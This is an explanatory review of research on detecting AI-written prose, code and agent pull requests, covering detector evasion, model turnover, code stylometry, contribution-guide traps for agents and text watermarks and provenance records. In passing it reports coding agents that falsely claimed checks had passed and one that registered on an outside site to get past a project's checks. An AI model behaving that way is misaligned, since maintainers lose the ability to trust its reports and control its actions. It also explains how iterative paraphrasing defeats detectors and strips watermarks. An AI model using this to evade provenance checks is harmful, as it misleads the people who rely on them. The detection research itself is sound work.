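Retraining helps against a disguise that already exists. But someone who can see a detector's results can keep adjusting the text until it passes, so whoever adjusts last has the advantage. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) tested a rewriter guided by one detector. It cut the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 88% across eight detectors, including ones that hadn't guided it. Ordinary paraphrasing sometimes backfired, raising Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate by 15%. Cheng and colleagues think the effect carries over because good detectors learn roughly the same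 features of human writing, so text that scores as more human on one also scores as more human on the others. They didn't test a commercial detector or retrain any of the eight.

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had an AI agent look for rewriting instructions that would get scientific abstracts past a detector. They then retrained their own classifier on the resulting text, and the agent tried again. They could not retrain Pangram, and the first round lowered the share of machine abstracts it caught from 96% to 27%. Retraining did not keep their own classifier reliable. In the third round, after training on everything from earlier rounds, it caught 49% of the machine text. The agent needed more attempts after each retraining, but it always found instructions that worked.

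Ren and colleagues then tested a detector that learns from the texts it is judging, without waiting for anyone to collect and label disguised text. It searches the whole batch for a large group of texts that resemble one another and differ from known human writing. This works because people who use the same tool get similar results. They mention two professors who asked their students to admit forbidden AI use and received a suspicious number of replies containing the words "sincerely apologize". In the last round, the adapting detector caught 99% of the machine text. Judging by the reported accuracy figures, both detectors also flagged about one human sentence in ten, which is far too many for accusing individuals. The rate might be lower on whole abstracts, but only Pangram judged those.

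The method's strength depends on how many people use the same disguise. A platform that receives many texts written with Chen's *Humanizer* could learn what its rules produce, but a private style file might be used for only a handful of texts, and nobody has tested how many the method needs in that setting. Ren and colleagues found that a fairly small amount of disguised text in the batch was enough, but their batches held only one kind of writing.

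### What survives optimisation

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, looked in Reddit comments for differences from human writing that might remain when text gets past a detector. They used models trained with other researchers' methods to fool a detector, and compared ordinary probability tests with a test called StyleDetect. It uses a model that learned to recognise individual human authors whatever they write about, and measures how close a text is to 100 samples of a language model's normal output.

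Training the models to fool Fast-DetectGPT lowered that test's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, but StyleDetect's only fell from 0.97 to 0.96. Training them against StyleDetect itself also left it at 0.96. StyleDetect had an unfair advantage because it was given 100 samples and the probability tests had none. But a third test, which used the same samples to compare topics and meaning, scored only about 0.66, so the style comparison made the difference. Rivera Soto and colleagues explain that a model told only to avoid machine habits has no human style to aim for, so it ends up with a style that no human has.

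They then built a rewriter that copies a particular person's style while avoiding detection. On single comments, it beat every detector they tried, including StyleDetect. To see whether more text would help the detectors, they averaged each detector's scores over several documents from the same source. The model trained only against a detector became detectable with five documents. The rewriter stayed hard to detect up to about 50 Reddit comments, but on blog posts, which it had not been trained on, five were enough.

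This is the best evidence so far for the fourth prediction, that more text from one source restores accuracy, but it only covers groups in which every document was machine-written. If a person writes half of an account's comments and an agent writes the rest, the average gap is half as large, and a reader needs about four times as many comments to reach the same accuracy. Teachers, conference organisers and platforms often have that much text already, but a maintainer looking at a new account's first pull request doesn't.

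Newer models can still be detected when they imitate a specific person. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) reports classifiers that detect such imitations after training only on other authors. One trained on Claude Opus's imitations detected GPT's with an AUROC of 0.91, and one trained on GPT's detected Claude Opus's with an AUROC of 0.89. The two companies' models therefore share habits that remain when they try to write like someone else. But at an AUROC of 0.9, a classifier rates a human text as more likely to be AI than an actual imitation about one time in ten, which makes it a weak basis for judging a single text.

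### New models

Even without disguise, detectors face text from models their makers had never seen. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on the results and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

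Classifiers trained on text from the model they were judging typically caught 99.9% of its rewrites. More often, a new model arrives before anyone has trained a classifier on its text. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The catch rate for Meta's previous release had been above 99%.

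The collapses came where vocabulary changed most. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of models used each word, and the more two models differed, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). They suggest using this difference in word use as an early warning, since measuring it takes only a sample of the new model's writing. The cause may be something that changes along with vocabulary, such as sentence structure, but the warning can still be useful.

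Detector makers can't solve this simply by training on every model. Running all 23 specialised classifiers together caught nearly every rewrite, but it flagged 11.9% of human abstracts because each classifier added some false flags. One classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it had trained on some of them. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, which matters because plenty of text by older models is still in circulation.

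Commercial detectors have the same problem, with different weaknesses. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites by each model. It wrongly flagged one human abstract. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, its lowest miss rate for any model, and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram had presumably trained on GPT-5 by then, and perhaps not on Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23 models. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. Pangram labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, but improved greatly after an update in May. The company had reported a 99.5% catch rate for GPT-5.4 at the time of release, and Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their prompt may explain the difference.

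*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested classifiers built on linguistic features. They did very well on the collection they were trained on and much worse on text from other models and other kinds of writing. The most accurate classifiers on that collection had overfitted, and simpler linear ones held up better.

Knowledge of AI writing habits goes stale partly because companies remove well-known habits from their models. The marketing firm Graphite had models rewrite 10,000 texts from before ChatGPT and found almost 13,000 words and phrases that the models used at least about twice as often as people, according to InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 almost never used the em dash, and OpenAI's Astra used it 88% less than people do. But both models had new habits. Opus 5.5 wrote "this matters" 116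 times as often as people did, and Astra favoured phrases like "may provide". A style file that bans em dashes therefore fixes a problem that some models no longer have, and a reader who treats the em dash as the main sign of AI will suspect human writers more often than AI.

General-purpose models might keep up better, since companies release new ones regularly anyway. *Frontier models need only one text* tested five detectors on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, too recent to be in any detector's training data. Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 97.6% of them. Changing every year mentioned in a separate set of texts to 2026 did not change the models' verdicts, so they were not simply treating recent texts as machine-written. The agreement doesn't show that either detector was accurate, though, because both could have missed the same disguised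 articles.

### Human writing changes too

Detectors also need examples of human writing, which are becoming harder to get. Emi and Spero's collection stops at 2021, so its examples become more outdated every year.

To measure how detectors age, Ren and colleagues pretended that language models had appeared in 2010. They trained a classifier on human abstracts from that year and tested it on human abstracts up to 2020. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is AI-written also drifted, putting the AI share of sentences in 2020 abstracts at 15.1% when the true figure was close to zero. Pangram, a large commercial detector, seems to age more slowly. Its estimate of AI use in recent abstracts was close to that of Ren and colleagues' most stable method, while the older-style classifiers reported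 a rise more than three times as large.

Newer text collected as human writing has the opposite problem, because some of it is AI-generated. Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist who founded the humanizer company HumanizeMy.ai, describes this problem by saying "the disguise becomes part of the answer key". If a detector's maker collects 10,000 essays from 2026 as examples of human writing, and 1,500 of them went through a humanizer, the classifier learns to treat humanized text as human and will pass more of it.

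TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reports the figures Mıhcı offers as evidence, from 18,989 research abstracts published between 2019 and 2026. Words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 in computational linguistics after late 2022, and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. They barely moved in mathematics, the comparison field. This is good evidence that the vocabulary of published research changed. But we can't tell from these counts whether a model wrote the abstracts or people had picked up its words, and the counts don't show that humanized text has entered any detector's training data. Mıhcı's company also gains if customers believe that detection is failing.

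In the same figures, "delve" fell from 2.75% of abstracts in 2024 to 0.12% of those in the incomplete 2026 sample. Newer models use it less, and people who learned that it looked suspicious probably stopped writing it or edited it out. Trueman (2026), in *I can't tell who's teaching who anymore*, describes doing this by hand, using a file called the "Literary Graveyard" that lists words and patterns to remove before publishing. A former boss also demanded the removal of correctly used em dashes, though Trueman had written that way for years before any chatbot did. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, reports that other writers are rethinking their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation for the same reason.

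Writers who deliberately avoid AI phrases follow much the same rules as an agent with a style file. Their prose moves away from the human examples of 2021, which can get it flagged, and towards the prose of agents with the same instructions. People who pick up AI phrases without noticing move towards undisguised machine text, which detectors recognise best. No study has measured how many people do either, so the size of the effect on false positive rates is unknown.

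Drift also makes detectors' results over time hard to interpret. If the share of flagged web pages rises, either more pages are machine-written or the detector has started to misjudge newer text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* includes drift in its statistical model, but has to assume that the drift is constant after the last control period and shared across similar groups of pages. The data for any one group can't separate a change in the detector from a change in the amount of AI text.

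### How long a measured accuracy lasts

A detector's measured false negative rate can go out of date in a day, when a new model is released. The 23 models in Nakajima and Mizuno's study came from only three companies, at an average of one every seven or eight weeks. Most of these releases barely affected detection, but a few left a detector nearly useless until it was retrained, which took about two months for GPT-5.4. An evader who can see the detector's verdicts can also make the measured rate obsolete on purpose, as the test against Pangram showed.

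Pangram's detector also changes quickly. Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May 2026 and retired it on 30 September. By November, researchers were using version 4.1. A published accuracy figure therefore usually describes software that readers can no longer run, and the new version may be better at detecting text from recent models and worse at detecting text from old ones.

A detector's measured false positive rate seems to stay valid longer than its detection rate, because human writing changes more slowly than models do. Pangram's single false flag among 5,000 abstracts is reassuring, but those abstracts date from 2009 to 2018, so they don't show how often it would flag someone who has spent three years reading chatbots' prose and avoiding the words they overuse. Measuring that would require recent writing from people who were observed while they wrote it. Such writing is expensive to collect,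 and Ren and colleagues think detector companies will have to pay for it.

A journal or software project that relies on a detector should therefore record its version and date, and test it again whenever a major model comes out. The test can be small. If the detector catches all of 60 texts written by the new model, its miss rate on that kind of text is probably below 5%. If it catches only 20, passing the detector is currently very weak evidence that a person wrote a text. The journal or project can repeat the test on text from a popular humanizer.

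## Can an agent be recognised by its code and conduct rather than its prose?

Besides prose, a pull request contains code, a record of the steps that produced the change, and a link to an account with a history. Instructions to sound human usually concern the prose, so a maintainer may still be able to recognise an agent from the rest.

### What identifies the author of code

Code stylometry identifies who wrote a program by its style. It works because two programmers who solve the same problem make different small choices. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, list the features that researchers measure. Some concern layout, such as tabs or spaces and the position of braces. Others concern wording, such as the length of variable names and the number of comments. Others concern structure. A program can turn source code into a tree of its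 parts, called an abstract syntax tree, and count how often the author uses each kind of loop or condition and how deeply they nest. A formatting tool quickly removes the layout differences but doesn't change the tree.

Bisztray and colleagues cite two systems that picked the right programmer about 92% of the time, one from 1,600 candidates and the other from 8,903. But much of the code came from programming contests, and in a later attack, deliberate edits to the code misled both systems in 99% of attempts.

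Models have coding habits too. Bisztray and colleagues had eight models write 32,000 C programs and trained a classifier on them. The classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.6% of the time, and identified the right model among five from different companies 95.4% of the time. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, then tested whether such habits survive reformatting. They gave 20 models 250 programming tasks, ten times each, and ran the 50,000 resulting programs through tools that change the code's appearance. The table shows how often their classifier named the right model.

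| Version of the code | Five OpenAI models | Ten models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Names shortened by a tool | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| Scrambled, then partly restored | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |

Removing comments and whitespace had nearly the same effect as shortening names. The classifier must therefore rely mostly on structure, such as how data moves through the program. Tihanyi and colleagues also tested it on 500 programs written for new tasks, and accuracy fell by only one or two points, so the classifier hadn't just memorised the tasks.

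However, both studies tested only code from a known list of models, so they could not measure how often a classifier would mistake human code for a model's.

### AI code against human code

Telling AI code from human code is harder, especially when it differs from the code a detector was trained on. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) built a test from two million samples by people and 77 models. They trained detectors on contest-style solutions in three programming languages, then tested them on other languages and everyday software. They concluded that the detectors were far from practical use.

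The newest study is more encouraging about whole files. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, took a small model for code and trained one version on machine-written files and another on human ones. Each token then gets a score:

$$s = \log p_{\text{AI}} - \log p_{\text{human}}$$

If the first version gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.2, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A closing bracket that both versions rate as highly probable scores close to zero. The detector averages the scores over the file. Binoculars, which also compares two models but is not trained on labelled code, did no better than guessing.

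Xu and colleagues tested the detector on code by recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 47% of files containing any AI code. A rival classifier had an AUROC of about 0.95 on files that a model had written from scratch, but only 0.57 to 0.65 when the model had filled gaps or tidied code inside a person's file. Most developers who use AI probably produce mixed files of this kind.

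On 19,445 files from before 2022, the false positive rate averaged below 1% across programming languages, but it was about ten times higher in the worst language.

Comments mattered much more for detection than formatting did. Removing all formatting lowered the detector's AUROC by only 3.5 points, while removing comments cut the share of files it caught from 47% to 21%. Comments are prose, so a style instruction can change them, but none of the six test settings included such an instruction.

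Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on disguised code in *Droid*. They told some models to "write like a human" and trained others to prefer human-like code. GPTZero, which was built for prose, did worse than chance, catching 10% of the disguised samples and wrongly flagging 47% of the human ones. Fast-DetectGPT caught 48% and wrongly flagged 16%. A detector trained on disguised code caught 92% and wrongly flagged 2%. The stylometry research predicted this recovery, but the test samples came from the same methods as the training samples, so an unfamiliar disguise would probably evade the detector more often.

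### Traces of agents on GitHub

The simplest way to find agents is to look for how they identify themselves. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted 2,830,284 pull requests by agents, which it identified by trailers, links to the tools' websites and accounts that only a tool's maker controls. Account names alone were unreliable, because some agents work under their user's name. The count leaves out any agent whose user has removed its signature.

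Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tried to identify agents by their habits, using 33,580 pull requests from five of them: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier used 41 measures, including the number of commits (saved steps in a change), the length of their messages, the spread of changes across files and the hour of submission. It reached an F-measure of 97.2% at naming the agent, but correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

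*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) corrected the first study's claim that Codex writes unusually detailed commit messages. It found that Codex wrote the shortest, with a median of 35 characters. The first study's ranking had shown that message length mattered, but not whether Codex's messages were long or short. Trailers had also distorted the measures by making one-line messages look longer, so *AgenTag* removed trailers, links and tool names before measuring anything.

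It also compared the agents with people, using 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. On an equal mix of agent and human pull requests, the classifier's F-measure was 0.89. The title and description alone gave 0.85, and the code alone gave 0.65, not far above guessing. On projects outside the training data, the F-measure for title and description fell to 0.81.

An F-measure of 0.89 is too low to justify accusing anyone. If errors are equally common in both directions, the error rate is about 11% each way. In a project with 300 agent contributions and 700 human ones, the classifier would catch 267 agent contributions and wrongly flag 77 human ones, so 22% of its flags would be wrong. At an F-measure of 0.81, 35% would be wrong. Some of the flags counted as wrong might be correct, because 334 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests carried explicit signs of an AI tool. Among the 87 "human" pull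 requests that the classifier rated most likely to be by agents, 39% carried such signs, although the classifier was not given them.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear that detection can survive a style instruction, because nearly all the signal was in descriptions and commit messages, which are prose. Even the 41 measures of conduct include the length of the description and its bullet points. When Ghaleb dropped the measures of formatting and text length, the score for naming the agent fell from 0.88 to 0.76. A classifier that always answered "Codex" would score about 0.51, so the remaining measures still help identify the agent. But these scores are for telling agents apart from one another, and the study gives no matching figure for telling agents from people.

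Some of an agent's habits don't depend on its wording. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", which a list of banned phrases would not change, though an update from its maker could. The data end in July 2025, and a classifier trained on the earlier pull requests already did worse on the later ones, with its F-measure for Devin falling from 0.88 to 0.71. Ghaleb thinks a project file telling the agent to write in a plain, human-like style would probably weaken detection, but did not test this.

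### Speed, volume and replies

Maintainers can also look at signs that Ghaleb's measures leave out, such as how quickly an account replies, how old it is and how many other projects it has approached that week. None of these has a published error rate comparable to the figures above, so the case for them rests on reasoning and maintainers' reports.

Reply time is the sign of an agent that is hardest to explain away. If a maintainer posts five paragraphs of review at four in the morning and a revised 400-line change that deals with all of them arrives two minutes later, no one could have typed it in that time. Volume and account age are weaker signs. An account created on Monday that has opened pull requests in thirty projects by Wednesday looks automated, but every newcomer has a new account, and a person might fix the same broken link in thirty places.

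A lack of clarifying questions can also suggest that an agent wrote the replies. If a reviewer writes that a function "should handle the other case too" and there are two other cases, many people would ask which one. An agent set to finish a task will often pick one without asking. A single such reply doesn't identify an agent, since plenty of people guess too, but twenty replies to vague comments without a single question would be stronger evidence.

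A reply to a review comment is now weak evidence that a contributor is human. In Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), the maintainer of a popular list of MCP servers, programs that connect AI models to tools, says he used to get a handful of good pull requests a day, and then the number rose to between 20 and 50 or more. Some of the agents behind them answered review comments, and at least one signed up for a website and configured a software build there to pass the list's checks. Others falsely claimed that checks had passed, but a maintainer can verify such claims however they are written.

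### Instructions that only an agent would follow

The same maintainer then tried a test that did not depend on style. He added a note for automated agents to the project's contribution guide, promising to fast-track their pull requests if they ended the title with three robot emojis. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis.

He estimated that another 8 came from agents that had not followed the note. If he was right, the test caught 21 of the 29 pull requests by agents, or 72%, and agents wrote 8 of the 19 unmarked ones. An unmarked title was therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the pull request. The estimate of 8 is one man's judgement from reading the pull requests, the method the test was meant to replace.

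False positives are also possible, because the note offered a reward and a person who read the guide might have added the emojis to jump the queue. A request with no reward would be a cleaner test, since a person would have no reason to follow it. The share of agents was also probably unusually high, because people who build tools for AI agents are likely to use agents to promote them. The result therefore doesn't show that half of all pull requests come from bots.

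The developers of Wagtail (2025), an open-source system for managing websites, openly instruct coding agents to disclose themselves in pull requests. They found that this worked well across many popular agents, though they gave no count. Their sample disclosure adds that "the code has not yet been reviewed by a human". An agent that copies this automatically may be wrong, because its user may already have reviewed the code.

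### An agent's traces don't show that nobody checked the work

All of this evidence concerns whether someone used an agent, not how carefully they reviewed its code. A developer can spend an afternoon reviewing a change Copilot wrote, then submit it with the "Initial plan" commit still there. Another can paste in unread AI code by hand and describe it in their own words, leaving no trace of an agent's conduct.

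Many projects care more about whether a person reviewed the code than whether an agent wrote it. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found that 74% of 118 project policies require a person's involvement, while 22% discourage AI. Traces of an agent can help show that a contributor broke a ban on AI, or broke a disclosure rule by not reporting its use, but they can't show that nobody read the code.

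Timing is a partial exception. The time between a maintainer's comment and the revised code limits how long anyone can have spent checking the revision. If 400 new lines arrive two minutes after the comment, nobody reviewed them properly.

### What it would cost to disguise conduct

An operator can disguise conduct as well as prose, sometimes easily. Removing a trailer takes one setting. In Ghaleb's data, this made little difference for most agents, but Claude Code's F-measure fell from 0.72 with every self-identifying mark left in to 0.45 without them. A trap in a contribution guide also loses its value once people know about it, and the maintainer of the MCP list published his. An agent that ignores the whole guide would avoid such traps, but it would also miss the project's rules on tests and formatting, giving a maintainer an ordinary reason to reject its work.

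Code is harder to disguise than prose because the rewritten version still has to run. Tihanyi and colleagues' results suggest that renaming and reformatting aren't enough to disguise it, and a deeper rewrite risks introducing bugs.

Speed and volume are the hardest signs of automation to give up, since they are usually why someone automates contributions. If an operator sends 350 pull requests a week, and an account looks human only if it sends no more than five, the operator needs 70 accounts, each with a believable history, and has to delay every reply. Someone who uses an agent for one change a month doesn't need to do any of this, because their conduct already looks like a person's. Conduct is therefore good evidence against bulk submitters but nearly useless against occasional users, who may still have submitted code they never read.

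## Do watermarks and signed records survive rewriting?

Besides the accidental signs of machine authorship described so far, the company that runs a model can mark its output on purpose, which EU law has required since August 2026. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that a matching test can find later. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file, identifying the tool that made it. A company can also store everything its models write and search that archive when someone asks about a text.

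### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known text watermark in 2023. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe it as a small push at the moment the model picks each token:

1. Software combines a secret key with the token just written and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, such as half.
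2. The software raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, so green tokens come up more often. A red token that the model strongly prefers still wins.
3. The next token produces a new split. No word is green throughout the text, so a reader sees nothing odd.
4. To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds every split and counts the green tokens.

A person who doesn't know the key will hit green tokens about as often as chance predicts. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, the test measures how far that is above chance, in standard deviations:

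$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose 140 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5. Unmarked text would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so *z* is 40/7.07, or 5.66. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would score that high.

If someone rewrites the text and only 120 tokens are still green, the score falls to 2.83, which about one in 350 unmarked texts would reach. That might be enough for a person checking a single essay. A service that checked a million human texts would wrongly flag about 2,800 at that threshold, so it would need a higher one and would miss the rewritten text.

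A longer text can make up for a partial loss of the watermark. If 480 of 800 tokens are green, the share is the same 60%, but *z* is back at 5.66. When the green share's excess over 50% halves, the test needs four times as much text, as with a half-disguised personal style. If the share falls to 50%, no length is enough.

Changing one token spoils the checks on both that token and the next, because each green list depends on the token before it. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, 0.75², or 56%, of the original checks remain valid, and the score in the example drops from 5.66 to about 3.2. If each green list depended on the four preceding tokens, 0.75⁵, or 24%, would remain valid.

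The formula treats every token as separate evidence, but if a description repeats the same phrase twenty times, the same pair of tokens gets the same colour each time. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) therefore counts only distinct pairs and replaces the *z* score with the exact binomial probability.

### Google's SynthID-Text

Raising the scores of green words makes the model's output slightly different. In its standard setting, Google's SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities the same and changes only the source of the randomness. The model draws several candidate tokens, and the key and the preceding tokens determine a number for each one. The candidates go through a knockout tournament in which the higher number advances, and the model writes the winner. The detector recomputes the numbers for every token in a text and averages them. A high average suggests a watermark.

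The key can only influence the text where the candidates differ. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". If "overcast" and "grey" each had a 50% chance, two draws would differ half the time. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word is almost certainly "Mathematica". If that word had a 99% chance, two draws would differ only about 2% of the time, so the key would have almost no influence on the choice.

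This makes the method weak on much of what agents produce. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. Before any editing, the detector found the mark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and in 56 to 59% of 400-token ones. On code its AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Code leaves few free choices, and the samples were short. Fewer than 1% of those from one model reached 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues detected the mark with a simple average, and Google's trained detector may do better.

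A commit note is even shorter. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an example paragraph in which eight words could have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, and four match in the ordinary one. But an unmarked text would match seven or more about one time in 28, so eight free choices are too few to show reliably whether a text is marked.

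### What editing and paraphrasing do to the mark

A style instruction on its own should leave a watermark in place. The instruction changes which words are likely, and the watermark key then influences the choice among them. In an example from Every, asking for an enthusiastic tone might raise the chance of "huge" from 15% to 70% without interfering with the watermark. The watermark should also survive when an agent loads Chen's *Humanizer* and rewrites its own draft, because the same model still picks the final words. This is an inference from how the watermark works, not a test result. Rules that make the text shorter or more predictable would weaken the signal.

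Rewriting by a different model usually removes a watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) paraphrased texts in which a detector had found a watermark. Afterward, the detector found none of the green-list watermarks and only one of the 59 SynthID watermarks. The SynthID setup was already poor, detecting 20% of marked texts and wrongly flagging 5.4% of unmarked ones, so many of the 59 had probably only just passed the detection threshold. The same paper cites 2025 results in which SynthID detection was still 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

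OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, starts out stronger. It combines the green-list idea with keyed random numbers and, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, a 2026 analysis of the scheme, limits how much of the model's normal variety the mark may use up. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's test results at a 1% false positive target. On psychology text, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, which is far less than a full rewrite.

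Some experimental marks hold up better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to mark its text when the prompt tells it to. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the AUROC for its three kinds of mark was between 0.80 and 0.87. Translating into French and back lowered detection only slightly, but summarising a text and expanding it again lowered the AUROC for one kind to 0.60. Even an AUROC of 0.87 can mean that few marked texts are caught when the threshold is strict enough for accusing people. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which used a green-list detector, found that paraphrasing and back-translation both weakened detection, and that longer texts recovered some of the signal, as the formula predicts.

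Nemecek and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that someone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. The assumptions are demanding, but a humanizer that uses a good model comes close to meeting them.

A model that rewrites a text may add its own watermark. A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude picks every word. If Claude paraphrases a text by Gemini, Claude's watermark probably replaces Gemini's. But each company uses its own key and there is no shared test, so a reader would have to check with every company separately.

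### Which companies watermark text

StealthGPT, the humanizer that Jabarian and Imas tested, claims that Claude and Gemini "embed an invisible watermark in everything they write" and that its rewriting removes the watermark. The claim appears in a notice on the page that carries Gherman (2026), *Is Pangram AI Detector Accurate?*

The claim that everything is watermarked is nearly right for Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers text from every model on a list that runs from Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2. It applies worldwide, including in Claude Code and through the API that developers use to build on the model. For six older models, changing the settings that control randomness can make the mark unreliable. Anthropic also says that it doesn't apply the mark where an exact output is required, so the claim is too broad for code and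 facts.

Nemecek and colleagues report that Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024 and evaluated the method on nearly 20 million live responses. This doesn't establish that an agent built on Gemini through the API produces watermarked text.

OpenAI built a text watermark years ago and in 2024 explained why it had not released it. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a change of course but still called the technology early, with significant limitations. According to Rijo, the watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and API customers elsewhere can switch it on.

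| Company | Text it marks | Who can test for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some enterprises, in a private preview |
| Google | Gemini's consumer products | No public tool, as of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users, with rollout from October 2026; optional through the API | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

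The French AI company Mistral published its own watermark on 2 December 2026. Its paper, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, reports that at 256 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method detects 91 to 95% of marked responses, more than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain. Publication alone doesn't show that Mistral's products use the watermark.

The second half of StealthGPT's claim is plausible, since sentence-level rewriting removes marks in the tests above. Its customers can't easily check, though, because most people have no way to test for Claude's mark, according to Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026). SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described a rush of removal tools within days of Anthropic's announcement, none with verified results. Many stripped metadata or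 hidden characters, which Claude's text watermark doesn't use.

Maintainers can't test for a mark, even if a pull request description still carries one. A European Commission (2026) study of text-marking methods lists accessibility as one of five requirements, meaning how easily people can verify a mark and interpret the result. The large companies' current systems do badly on it, though the companies have a reason to keep their tests private, since evaders could tune their rewrites against a public one.

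A detected watermark shows only that a model was involved. If a developer drafts in Polish and has Claude translate the text, the whole translation carries the watermark, even though every idea in it is the developer's. Text that Claude has only lightly proofread may contain too few of its words for the watermark to be detected.

### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for provenance records. The tool that makes a file attaches a record of the file's origin and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check who signed the record and whether it has been altered since. According to OpenAI, a record can include which tool created the file and when. Anthropic attaches these records to supported files that Claude generates and offers a free public checker.

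A signature either matches the content or doesn't, whereas a watermark fades gradually as someone edits the content. The signed record is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the causes, which is why the company also adds a SynthID watermark to its images.

Plain text has nowhere to store a signed record, so when somebody copies a paragraph from a signed document into an email or a pull request, the record stays with the original file. Hidden characters could in principle carry information with the text, but software can strip them without changing any words. An agent that writes a pull request description directly in GitHub never creates a file to which a record could be attached.

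A watermark and a signed record can give different results for the same file. If someone pastes Claude's paragraphs into their own document, the text is watermarked but has no record, while a finished report that Claude converts to another format may get a record and almost no watermark.

### Storing outputs for later lookup

According to the newsletter writer mvidmar, the second draft of the EU's code of practice on marking stated that no single technique was enough and called for "centralized logging or fingerprinting" alongside metadata and watermarks. In such a system, the AI company saves each output, or a compressed fingerprint of it, and later compares submitted text with those records.

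An exact match would fail after one changed comma, so a usable lookup system has to compare pieces of text. Suppose it stores every run of five consecutive words. A 200-word text has 196 such runs, and if an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random, about 24%, or 46 runs, survive. An unrelated human text would share hardly any runs with that output, so the match would still be clear. Lookup could therefore withstand edits that defeat a watermark, and it would work on code and facts, which allow few alternative wordings to carry a watermark. A full paraphrase would leave few runs intact, and searching by meaning instead would produce false matches for short, common messages like "Fix typo in README".

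The privacy risk is high because the company would have to keep what its models wrote for every user, including medical advice, legal drafts and employers' private code. Thieves or courts could obtain it. Storing only fingerprints of the text would reduce the risk, but anyone allowed to search them could still test guesses. For example, an employer could submit a resignation letter to find out whether a chatbot had written it.

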